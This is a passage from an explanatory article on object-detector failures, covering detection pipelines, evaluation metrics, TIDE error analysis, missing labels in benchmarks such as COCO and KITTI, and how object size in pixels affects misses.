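# Why object detectors miss objects: failure analysis by size and occlusion

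## How a detector finds or misses an object

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding every object in an image that belongs to a fixed list of classes, such as person, car or dog, and marking where each one is. Ramos and Sappa (2025), in *A Decade of You Only Look Once (YOLO) for Object Detection*, describe the usual output for each object as a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors are used in self-driving cars, surveillance cameras, medical imaging software and some aids for blind people. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of such aids, includes one that pairs a detector with a small camera and a phone app to pick out obstacles.

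Modern detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which people have marked the correct boxes. These labels are the ground truth. Researchers hold some of them back from training and use them to score the finished detector. The most common benchmark is COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes.

### One pedestrian, step by step

Take a street photograph, 640 pixels on each side, that contains one pedestrian 200 pixels tall and 80 wide.

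The first part of the network turns the photograph into feature maps, which are coarse grids over the image. Each cell holds a list of numbers that summarise the patterns in and around that patch. Detectors compute several of these grids at different resolutions. In YOLOv8, a member of the widely used YOLO family, the grids for a 640-pixel image have 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 cells (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*). A cell is therefore 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and engineers call this width the stride. The detector uses the finest grid for small objects and the coarsest for large ones.

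Deep layers of a network carry more information about what an object is, but their grids are coarse. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, dealt with this by enlarging the deep maps step by step and adding them to the finer ones. The result is a pyramid whose levels 2 to 5 have strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. A formula then picks the level on which the detector examines a box of width $w$ and height $h$:

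$$k = \lfloor 4 + \log_2(\sqrt{wh}/224) \rfloor$$

The formula assigns the pedestrian to level 3, where she covers 25 by 10 cells. At twice the distance, she is 100 pixels tall and 40 wide, and the formula assigns her to level 2. The stride there is half as long, so she still covers 25 by 10 cells. At four times the distance, the formula gives level 1, which the pyramid does not have, so she stays on level 2 and covers only about 12 by 5 cells.

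To produce candidate boxes, many detectors next lay a dense set of reference boxes, called anchors, over the grids. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first scores each anchor for how likely it is to contain any kind of object and sends only the best to its second stage. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, keeps them all. In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues count 1,000 candidates from Faster R-CNN and 163,206 from RetinaNet for a single image of 640 by 480 pixels. If no candidate covers the pedestrian, the later steps cannot detect her. When Lin and colleagues added the pyramid to the candidate stage of Faster R-CNN, the share of objects that 1,000 candidates covered (averaged over several standards of fit) rose by 8.0 percentage points overall and by 12.9 points for small objects.

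Newer designs often drop the anchors and predict boxes directly from points on the grid. These designs can fail during training as well as in use. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developer's own paper on a recent YOLO version, explains that a common training method for the family uses only the grid points that fall inside a labelled box. An object smaller than the finest stride may contain no grid point, in which case the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 adds a rule that guarantees tiny objects some candidates.

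For each candidate, one small network shifts and stretches the box to improve the fit, and another scores every class and, in many designs, "background". The detector then discards every box whose score falls below the confidence threshold. Researchers choose different thresholds. Miller and colleagues used 0.3 in their experiments, and Zimmermann and colleagues used 0.5. If a pedestrian's best box scored 0.4, the same network on the same photograph would keep it at a threshold of 0.3 and discard it at 0.5.

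At this stage, several boxes usually surround the same pedestrian because neighbouring candidates all fit her fairly well. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The boxes that non-maximum suppression keeps are the detector's output.

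Suppression works as long as two heavily overlapping boxes surround the same object. Suppose a second pedestrian of the same size stands 20 pixels to the right of the first and partly behind her. Their true boxes share an area of 60 by 200 pixels and together cover 100 by 200, so the IoU is 0.6. If the suppression limit is 0.5, the detector discards one of the two boxes even when both are perfect.

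### Detectors without a suppression step

A second family of detectors is based on DETR (Detection Transformer), which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. Instead of anchors, DETR uses 100 queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training and then kept the same for every image. Each query draws information from the whole feature map and from the other queries, then produces either one box with a class or the label "no object". One hundred queries are more than enough for COCO, where images contain seven objects on average and at most 63 in the training set.

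DETR does not need non-maximum suppression because of how it is trained. For every training image, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, choosing the pairing whose class scores and box positions best match the labels overall. Training pushes all the unpaired queries towards "no object". A second box on the same pedestrian therefore counts as an error, and the model learns to produce one box per object. To test this, Carion and colleagues added suppression to the output of the final layers, which slightly reduced accuracy because it deleted correct boxes.

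The original DETR was very slow to train. *From White Canes to Edge AI* recounts that Deformable DETR (2021) sped up training roughly tenfold and that RT-DETR (2024) was the first of the family to run in real time. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors built on convolutional networks, the older and still common type, still depend on suppression in 2026, while YOLO26 can run with or without it. A DETR-style detector avoids the specific failure with the two overlapping pedestrians, but it can still miss one of them if no query locates her or if the query that does gets a score below the threshold.

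### Scoring the output

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth. A detection is correct if its class is right, its IoU with a labelled object reaches a set value (usually 0.5), and no other detection has already been matched to that object. Any other detection is a false detection, or false positive. A labelled object that no detection matches is a missed object, or false negative.

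Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. False positives per image is the number of false detections divided by the number of images.

Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, work through an example with 12 photographs that contain 12 cats between them. A detector produced 12 boxes with scores from 0.76 to 0.99. Their list gives these results at three thresholds:

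| Confidence threshold | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 recovers five cats and adds one false box. No lower threshold would recover the twelfth cat from this list of boxes, because it shares a photograph with another cat and the only box there matches that other cat.

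Real miss rates can be far higher than 8 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3 and a required IoU of 0.5, Miller and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN missed 10,463 of 36,335 labelled objects in COCO's validation images, or 28.8 per cent. RetinaNet missed 32.7 per cent. Both designs are several years old, and COCO contains many small objects, so these figures don't show what a current detector would miss on a clear road.

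Benchmarks usually report average precision (AP), a single figure that covers all thresholds. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced by gradually lowering the threshold. The standard calculation first smooths the curve by giving each level of recall the best precision reached at that level or higher. In the cat example, the eight highest-scoring boxes are all correct, so recall reaches 8/12 at a precision of 1. Three more correct boxes raise recall to 11/12, at a smoothed precision of 11/12. The area is 8/12 × 1 + 3/12 × 11/12, or about 0.90. COCO's version averages AP over the classes and over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes also raise the score. Papers report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

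AP is useful for ranking detectors but describes their misses poorly. It combines results across many confidence thresholds, so it doesn't show how many pedestrians a detector will miss at the threshold used in a car. It can also hide large differences between kinds of object. In the experiments of Carion and colleagues, DETR and a well-tuned Faster R-CNN both reached 42.0 AP, but DETR scored lower on small objects (20.5 against 26.6) and higher on large ones (61.1 against 53.4). The gap between sizes remains in a recent detector with a DETR-style final stage. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GTR*, report 59.4 AP for their largest model, with 42.1 on small objects and 76.4 on large ones.

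### Why a miss is hard to notice

All of these measures need ground-truth labels, which a detector running on a real street does not have. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that without labels, a running system cannot directly check for missed objects, phantom objects, wrong classes or wrong box sizes.

Misses are harder to catch than false detections. A false detection produces a box with a position, a class and a score, so a person or a second sensor can check whether anything is there. A miss produces no box, and if the missed pedestrian was alone in the street, the output is the same as for an empty street. Zimmermann and colleagues call such cases silent failures. Someone auditing the detector afterwards can find false detections by checking the boxes, but has to search every image in full to find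 the misses.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Cheng and colleagues list four sources: other sensors, background knowledge such as the laws of motion, consistency from one frame to the next, and the internal workings of the network. All four have gaps. For example, comparing frames can reveal that the detector missed a pedestrian who appeared in five frames and vanished in the sixth, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the detector never found. Delay also matters because the car keeps moving until the miss is noticed. At ten frames per second, the rate in an example by Cheng and colleagues, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames, and about 14 metres if a miss goes unnoticed for one second.

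Engineers can build such checks into a runtime monitor, which watches a deployed detector and warns when it has probably failed. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) defines safety monitors more broadly, as components that check whether a system is violating a safety requirement and trigger a corrective action. If a car has probably missed someone, the action might be a cautious stop or a call to a human operator. Some monitors examine the incoming image, others the detector's feature maps or its final boxes. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) includes the approach of training a second network on the first network's past successes and failures. Like the detector, the monitor has no ground truth at run time, so it will miss some failures and raise some false alarms.

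Testing or monitoring a detector well depends on knowing which kinds of object it tends to miss. An object's size here means how much of the image it takes up, so a distant lorry can be smaller than a nearby child. An object is occluded when something else in the scene hides part of it, as a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, and truncated when the edge of the image cuts it off. Zimmermann and colleagues, citing a 2012 study, call size and occlusion the dominant factors in detector failures, but this claim needs checking against the study itself.

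## Deciding what counts as a missed object

The number of objects a detector misses depends partly on how the evaluator counts them. The evaluator decides how closely a box must fit, which scores are too low to keep, whether the class must be right, and which objects to leave out. Errors in the labels, many of them among small objects, also affect the count.

### Five people and four counting rules

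Suppose a photograph contains five people. For each person, the table lists the IoU and confidence of the best box, then the result under four rules. Each rule's column heading gives the required IoU, then the confidence threshold.

| Person | IoU | Confidence | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.95 | found | found | found | found |
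| B | 0.45 | 0.90 | missed | missed | found | found |
| C | 0.70 | 0.35 | missed | found | found | found |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | missed | missed | missed | found |
| E | no box | no box | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| **Misses** | | | **4** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

The network produced the same boxes in every column, but the miss rate ranges from 80 to 20 per cent.

To measure how a deployed system performs, the evaluator should use the confidence threshold at which that system runs. A lower threshold is useful for diagnosis because it separates person D, who received a well-placed box with a low score, from person E, who received no box at all. In *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, Adeniji et al. (2026) kept every box that scored at least 0.10 so that their error analysis would include as many candidates as possible. A threshold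 of 0.05 would be a poor basis for a safety claim, because a detector running at 0.05 would usually produce many false boxes as well.

The required IoU depends on how the system uses the box. A requirement of 0.5 allows comparison with published results. It also suits systems that need the box's position, for instance those that use the point where the box meets the road to estimate how far away a pedestrian is. A box that covered only the upper 45 per cent of a pedestrian's body would fail this requirement, and it would put the feet in the wrong place. If the system only has to brake when someone is ahead, that box is good enough and a requirement of 0.1 makes more sense.

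The choice of overlap threshold can greatly change the number of misses. In the 2012 study by Hoiem and colleagues, accepting a 10 per cent overlap removed 40 to 85 per cent of them. But a threshold this loose can also credit the detector with finding a pedestrian whom a badly placed box happened to enclose, because a box ten times the area of the pedestrian inside it has an IoU of 0.1.

In three-dimensional detection, researchers often use distance instead of IoU. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, a detection of the right class matches an object if their centres are less than 2 metres apart. A pedestrian therefore counts as found even if the predicted box is centred 1.9 metres away.

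Whether an object with the wrong label should count as missed also depends on how the detections are used. Under the standard rule, a pedestrian counts as missed if the detector draws a perfect box around her but labels it "cyclist". That is reasonable if the car predicts the movements of cyclists and pedestrians differently. For emergency braking, the evaluator can merge the two classes and count her as found.

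When people stand close together, the order of matching can change how many count as missed. The two overlapping pedestrians from the previous section have true boxes 80 pixels wide and 20 pixels apart. Suppose a detector without a suppression step produces one box 9 pixels to the right of the first pedestrian's true position and another 8 pixels to the left of it. The right-hand box has an IoU of 0.80 with the first pedestrian and 0.76 with the second, while the left-hand box has an IoU of 0.82 with the first and 0.48 with the second. If the right-hand box has the higher score and the program matches boxes in order of confidence, as Adeniji et al. did, that box is matched to the first pedestrian. The left-hand box overlaps the second pedestrian too little to match, so the second pedestrian counts as missed. If the program instead gives each person the box with the highest overlap, both pedestrians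 count as found.

### Objects left out of the count

Most benchmarks exclude some visible objects from scoring. COCO's annotators may label a few members of a dense group individually and draw a single "crowd" box around the rest. The scoring program doesn't count anything in that box as missed. Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, has similar group labels for people and bicycles. Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, marks some ambiguous or partly hidden objects as "difficult".

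KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, has "don't care" regions, which mark areas where annotators left objects unlabelled. Its labelling guidelines also set a minimum height of 25 pixels. These exclusions make sense for ranking detectors, since it would be unfair to penalise one for finding a person whom the annotators skipped. But they can hide misses that matter in a safety assessment. If a car has to react to pedestrians far enough away to appear 20 pixels tall, a miss rate for pedestrians over 25 pixels excludes them.

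### Sorting errors with TIDE

A count of misses does not show what the detector got wrong. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, introduced a toolbox that sorts detection errors into six types and estimates the cost of each. It needs only the detector's output and the labels. With the usual settings, the types are:

| Error type | Definition | How TIDE corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Changes the class |
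| Localization | Right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Moves the box onto the object |
| Both | Wrong class and IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Deletes the box |
| Duplicate | Right class and position, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object | Deletes the box |
| Background | IoU of 0.1 or less with every object | Deletes the box |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localization error accounts for | Removes the object from the count |

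To measure the cost of an error type, TIDE corrects every error of that type, recalculates AP and records the gain:

$$\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP$$

Here $AP_o$ is the score after correction $o$. Each calculation starts from the detector's original output. An older COCO tool corrected the error types one after another, keeping the earlier corrections, which exaggerated how much the last type lowered the score. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of two corrections, background errors appeared to lower the score much less.

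In the previous section's example, the detector found 11 of the 12 cats and produced one false box, for an AP of 89.6. Removing the missed cat from the count leaves 11 cats and raises AP to 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × 11/12, or 97.7, a gain of 8.1 points. If the false box is a background error, deleting it instead raises AP to 91.7, a gain of 2.1. Doing both raises AP to 100, a gain of 10.4, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. Bolya and colleagues show that the combined gain usually exceeds the sum, so the separate gains are not shares of the total.

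Correcting a miss by removing the object avoids having to choose a score for an added box. Bolya and colleagues tried adding a correct box with several different scores. A score of 1 made misses look very damaging, while the lowest score made them look almost harmless for detectors that output many low-scoring boxes.

TIDE's "Missed" category is narrower than the usual meaning of a missed object. If the evaluator keeps every box in the five-person example, TIDE puts person B under localization and only person E under Missed. If the evaluator first discards boxes below 0.5, persons C, D and E all become Missed. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a study of underwater detection, also notes that classification and localization errors are formally false positives but leave an object unmatched. TIDE therefore offers a separate calculation that corrects all false negatives, whatever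 their cause.

### What TIDE has shown about misses

Bolya and colleagues analysed seven models, including Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also traces each object's outline. Its boxes reached an AP of 61.7 on COCO at a required IoU of 0.5. Correcting the errors in the Missed category would have raised AP by 7.0 points, compared with 6.2 for localization, 4.1 for background and 3.3 for classification. Correcting all false negatives would have raised it by 15.3 points.

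Raising the IoU threshold to 0.8 changed this balance. The Missed category lowered the score by almost the same amount as before, 6.9 points, but the reduction from localization errors rose to 31.6 points and that from all false negatives together to 32.1. Many of the extra false negatives were objects the detector had found but boxed imprecisely.

Of the models tested, Hybrid Task Cascade, which has an added component for objects that resemble the background, had the lowest Missed error. It also had the highest background error, apart from one unusual real-time model. FCOS, which doesn't use anchors, had one of the lowest Missed errors. Bolya and colleagues suggest that detectors with anchors tend to miss objects that no anchor fits. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchors.

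The dataset also mattered. Missed objects were a large problem on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. The first edition of the paper found that misses dominated on LVIS too, a version of COCO with over 1,200 mostly rare classes. That result came from an oversight in the software, and the corrected version counted almost all of these errors as classification errors instead.

To analyze errors by object size, TIDE corrects only the errors that involve objects in a given size range and measures the effect on overall AP. The toolbox uses five ranges, with boundaries at 16², 32², 96² and 288² pixels of area. Hybrid Task Cascade and TridentNet, a detector designed to handle different sizes, had the same overall classification and localization errors, but TridentNet did better on medium objects and Hybrid Task Cascade did better on large ones. This comparison covered classification and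 localization errors, so it doesn't show how the miss rate changes with size.

Later researchers have applied TIDE to newer detectors. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid* (2026) reports results for a modified YOLOv10 on VisDrone, a set of drone photographs full of small objects. Misses still lowered average precision more than any other type of error, by 10.2 points, compared with 6.4 for background errors. The modifications had reduced the loss from misses by 2.1 points. The paper attributes this reduction to an extra, finer detection grid, but the modified model also differed from the original in other ways.

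*From Spatial to Spectral* (2026) reports that small-object detectors miss fewer objects and make fewer localization errors when they preserve more fine image detail. The paper attributes the improvement to the preserved detail, but a change to the network can reduce errors for other reasons.

Localization errors sometimes lower a model's score more than misses do. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) reports that Poly-DETR, a DETR-style model that outlines objects with polygons, would gain 4.2 points from correcting misses and more than 8.7 from correcting localization. These gains come from different data and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models.

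TIDE's AP calculation does not suit every new detector. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) counts the errors of each TIDE type without using confidence scores. These counts are easier to read as misses, but they don't show how much each error affects AP.

### What the output alone cannot show

TIDE compares the detector's final boxes with the labels and uses nothing from inside the network. If a pedestrian has no box, TIDE doesn't show whether the network produced no candidate, the network gave a good candidate too low a score, or non-maximum suppression removed a good candidate. An engineer would fix each of these faults differently.

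Some methods use the network's internal data but start from its output boxes, which causes a similar problem. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses the internal data for each box to predict whether the box is wrong. A missed object has no box, and therefore no such data, so the method excludes misses and the paper evaluates them separately.

TIDE also examines one detector at a time, so it doesn't show whether two detectors with the same Missed error missed the same objects. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) matches each detector's output to the labels and sorts the objects into those that both detectors found, only one found, or neither found. In a comparison of two versions of Mask R-CNN on COCO, the version with much higher recall still missed some objects that the other found. In a second test, adding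 visual noise to the photographs caused many new misses, but the detector also found a few objects that it had missed in the clean images.

### Errors in the labels

Every method so far takes the labels as the truth. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues tested this assumption in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (September 2026) by relabelling images from Pascal VOC, COCO, KITTI and Cityscapes. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point, each adding to the previous marks. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box around each point. At least 11 people voted on the class, and the votes gave each object a probability rather than a fixed label. Experts removed duplicates.

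The project covered all of COCO's 5,000 validation images and the labelled images of KITTI and Pascal VOC. It relabelled Cityscapes' validation images from scratch, but only added objects to the existing labels for the training images.

To check the result, experts searched 600 random images from each dataset (all 500 validation images for Cityscapes) and counted the visible objects that lacked a label. The table gives the share missing from the original labels. The last three columns come from a separate comparison of the old and new labels. They show the number of new objects that had an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box and a class probability of at least 0.5.

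| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Unlabelled in expert check | Missing labels, any height | At least 25 pixels tall | At least 40 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 3,654 | 2,034 | 1,233 |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 16,219 | 7,224 | 3,182 |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 22,710 | 4,530 | 1,179 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 5,249 | 4,041 | 2,477 |

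Objects under 40 pixels tall account for most of the missing labels in all four datasets: 95 per cent in KITTI, 80 per cent in COCO, 66 per cent in Pascal VOC and 53 per cent in Cityscapes. These percentages don't give the chance that an object this small lacks a label, which would require a count of all objects at each height.

Many labels are missing because of the datasets' rules. Of KITTI's 22,710 missing labels, 16,060 lie in "don't care" regions. In COCO, crowd boxes account for a substantial part of the missing labels, and some of the largest increases in label counts are for objects found in piles or rows, such as carrots (from 371 to 2,039) and books (from 1,161 to 3,218). Labels for people also increased, from 11,004 to 16,667.

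The 16,219 labels missing from COCO are 31.5 per cent of the new set, but the expert check found only 13.1 per cent missing. Different treatment of crowds may explain part of the gap. Other projects have relabelled the same 5,000 images and counted 41,000 and 47,000 objects, according to Theodoridis and colleagues, so the true number depends heavily on what annotators count as a separate object. The same expert check found that the new labels also lacked some objects, from 3.8 per cent in Cityscapes to 11.6 per cent in KITTI.

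An earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), relabelled pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Annotators searched for people both by drawing boxes directly and by marking points first. Eleven others then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. Doubtful cases received more votes. Multiplying the two results gave the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

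The table shows how many pedestrians did not overlap any original label. The number depends on how sure the annotators had to be and on whether "don't care" regions count.

| Minimum height | Whole image, probability at least 0.5 | Whole image, at least 0.8 | Outside "don't care", at least 0.5 | Outside "don't care", at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 683 | 272 | 341 | 121 |
| 25 pixels | 454 | 218 | 228 | 97 |
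| 40 pixels | 157 | 83 | 91 | 42 |

The study found that the original labels missed between 18 and 49 per cent of pedestrians, including people whose original box had an IoU below 0.5 with the new one. The lower figure comes from 97 absent labels and 109 badly placed ones, for pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall. With a minimum of 40 pixels, the same calculation gives 129 errors, or about 13 per cent. The range is wide mainly because annotators disagreed about many of the extra people. Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 60 per cent of the 683 extra people.

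### How label errors distort the miss rate

Missing labels usually make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a test set has 100 labelled pedestrians and the detector misses 20, for a miss rate of 20 per cent. The images also contain 25 small pedestrians without labels, and the detector misses 20 of those. It has really missed 40 of 125 people, or 32 per cent. In general, if the miss rate is $m_L$ on the $N_L$ labelled objects and $m_U$ on the $N_U$ unlabelled ones, the true rate is

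$$m = \frac{m_L N_L + m_U N_U}{N_L + N_U}$$

The measured rate $m_L$ is too low whenever the unlabelled objects are harder to detect than the labelled ones. Small, distant objects usually are.

Doubtful labels, by contrast, inflate the miss count. If 10 of the 100 labels mark mannequins or reflections and the detector correctly ignores them, they account for half of its 20 apparent misses. Without them, it has missed 10 of 90, or 11 per cent. A badly drawn label can have the same effect, because a correct box may then fall short of the required IoU. Bolya and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen objects from Mask R-CNN's Missed category on COCO and judged that 11 involved wrong or ambiguous labels. Among the 100 most confident localization errors, 22 involved a crowd box that annotators had not marked as a crowd, so the scoring program treated the whole group as one object.

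Penquitt and colleagues measured the combined effect by testing detectors on the old labels and on the new ones, using only new labels with a probability of at least 0.8. RT-DETR, trained on the old labels, had a recall of 63.6 per cent on COCO's original labels and 57.6 per cent on the new ones. (This recall is averaged over several IoU thresholds and counts only the ten highest-scoring boxes, so crowded scenes lower it too.) On Pascal VOC, its recall fell from 82.3 to 76.0 per cent. On Cityscapes, it rose from 42.3 to 50.1 per cent, probably in part because the relabelling dropped objects that annotators found doubtful, and the new validation set has 13 per cent fewer cars.

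The largest change was on KITTI, where RT-DETR's recall fell from 82.2 to 36.9 per cent. Recall rose from 50.7 to 61.7 per cent for Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and was not trained specifically on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. This would be a serious problem for safety testing, because training on images with unlabelled distant cars can teach a detector to treat such cars as background, and a test set with the same missing labels will not reveal the error.

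Automatic label checking helps, but it tends to overlook the same objects that detectors miss. Most methods run a detector and have people review the boxes that have no matching label. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, the two detectors found at most 186 and 260 of 330 label errors, and under looser criteria up to 66 per cent of errors went unnoticed. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which deliberately damages labels and trains a network to spot the damage. The researchers identified 459 real errors in Cityscapes, which led to a revised version of the dataset. But this method also uses another network's predictions as part of its input. If people correct only the errors that detectors help them find, the objects that detectors overlook are the most likely to stay unlabelled, and the measured miss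 rate stays too low.

A person has to search the whole of each image in at least a random sample of the test set. The evaluator can then calculate the miss rate twice, first for objects that nearly all annotators recognise and then with the doubtful ones included. Reporting both results by object height shows the heights at which uncertainty about the labels is large enough to change the conclusion.

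## Measuring the effect of object size

To test whether a detector misses small objects more often than large ones, an evaluator can group the labelled objects by size and calculate the miss rate for each group. The result depends on how the evaluator defines size, and on whether they measure it in the original photograph or in the smaller copy that many detectors receive.

### Ways to define size

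Most papers measure an object's area in pixels and use COCO's limits. An object is small if it covers less than 32² (1,024) pixels, large if it covers more than 96² (9,216), and medium if it is in between. Shared limits make papers easier to compare, but area doesn't capture an object's shape. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) tests detectors on orchard photographs where fruit stalks often appear as narrow structures. A stalk of 100 by 8 pixels has a smaller area than a young fruit of 30 by 30 pixels, although it is over three times as long.

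The meaning of "small" also varies between fields. In their survey *Small Object Detection*, Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues (2025) note that moving objects in satellite video often measure less than 20 by 20 pixels. Under one scheme in the same survey, objects of up to 4,500 square pixels count as "tiny", which is more than four times COCO's limit for small objects.

Some studies instead measure size as the object's share of the image area and call an object small if it covers less than 1 per cent. Resizing the whole image doesn't change this share, but the share doesn't show how many pixels the object has. One per cent of a 640 by 640 image is the area of a square 64 pixels wide, which is medium by COCO's definition, while 1 per cent of a 2,048 by 1,024 image is the area of a square about 145 pixels wide, which is large.

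An object's share of the image also affects how easily a detector can place a box correctly by chance. In *Detecting avocados to zucchinis* (2013), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues measured this for 1,000 classes. For each class, they laid one object's box over the other images and counted how often it matched an object there with an IoU of at least 0.5. The average was 20.8 per cent, but for ping-pong balls it was below 0.2 per cent. They then compared these figures with the accuracy of two leading systems from 2012 and found a correlation of 0.64 for a neural network and 0.32 for an older design that models objects as flexible arrangements of parts. The network was more accurate overall but lost accuracy faster as objects got smaller, so a size effect measured on one detector may not hold for another.

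Height is usually the most practical measure of a pedestrian's size. It changes less than width or area when someone turns sideways or takes a long step, and it relates directly to distance. But annotators have to estimate the full height when a parked car hides the legs. If the label covers only the visible part, a nearby, half-hidden adult can end up in the same size group as a distant one.

Size can also be measured by ranking each object against others of its class, as Hoiem and colleagues did in their 2012 study. If most small objects in a dataset are bottles and most large ones are buses, a comparison by area partly compares bottles with buses. Ranking within each class avoids this problem but discards absolute size. A bus in the smallest tenth of buses may cover more pixels than a bottle in the largest tenth of bottles.

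Resizing images can make object area and height misleading. Bernotas (2026), in *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection*, trained five detectors with an input size of 640 pixels on BDD100K, a set of road scenes whose images are 1,280 pixels wide. The thesis sorted objects by their size in the original images, so an object at COCO's upper limit for small, 32 by 32 pixels, was about 16 by 16 in the detectors' input. Measuring size in original pixels is fairer for comparing detectors with different input sizes, because each size group contains the same objects for every detector, but input pixels are more useful for explaining why a detector failed.

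### From distance to pixels

For a camera with little lens distortion, the height of an upright person in the image is

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $H$ is the person's real height in metres, $Z$ is the distance ahead of the camera in metres, and $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. The table uses a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The last column assumes that the original image is 2,048 pixels wide and that software shrinks it to 640, which multiplies every length by 0.3125.

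| Person | Distance | Height in original image | Height after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.7 m | 22 m | 155 pixels | 48 pixels |
| Adult, 1.7 m | 100 m | 34 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Child, 1.1 m | 22 m | 100 pixels | 31 pixels |
| Child, 1.1 m | 100 m | 22 pixels | 7 pixels |

Doubling an object's distance halves its height in the image and quarters its area. If a person's box is 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, the box around the adult at 22 metres covers about 9,550 pixels in the original image, which is large by COCO's limits. In the shrunken image it covers about 930 pixels, which is small. An evaluator who sorts objects by original size would count a failure to detect her in the shrunken image as a missed large object.

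A child at 65 metres is as tall in the image as an adult at 100 metres. A minimum pixel height therefore excludes children at shorter distances than adults. With this camera, a minimum of 25 pixels includes adults up to 136 metres away but children only up to 88 metres. If the safety requirement is given as a distance, the evaluator should convert it to a pixel height separately for adults and children.

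### Why few pixels lead to misses

The adult at 100 metres measures about 11 by 4 pixels in the shrunken image. The finest grid in YOLOv8 has cells 8 pixels wide, so her box covers less area than one cell. The numbers that describe this cell also describe the road or wall around her. Nikouei and colleagues add that repeated downsampling inside the network removes edges and textures that would help distinguish her from the background.

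The same grid also causes a problem during training, because many YOLO detectors learn about an object only from grid points inside its box. The child at 100 metres has a box of about 7 by 3 pixels. If the box falls at a random position, the chance that it contains a point of the finest grid is 7/8 × 3/8, or about one in three. YOLO26 corrects this by enlarging the box when it selects grid points. According to Jocher and colleagues, it lengthens any side shorter than the finest stride, by default to the stride of the second grid. With strides of 8 and 16, the child's box becomes 16 by 16 and covers four points of the finest grid. The network still learns to predict the original 7 by 3 box.

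Anchor-based detectors have a related problem, because a small object may not fit any anchor well. Suppose the smallest anchor has an area of 1,024 pixels. In the full-size image, the box around the child at 100 metres is about 22 by 9 pixels, an area of 198 pixels. Even if the anchor encloses her, the IoU is only 198/1,024, or 0.19, and the network has to shrink the anchor to about a fifth of its area to fit her.

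IoU is also harsh on small boxes. If a predicted box has the right size but lies $d$ pixels to one side of a true box of width $w$, then

$$IoU = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

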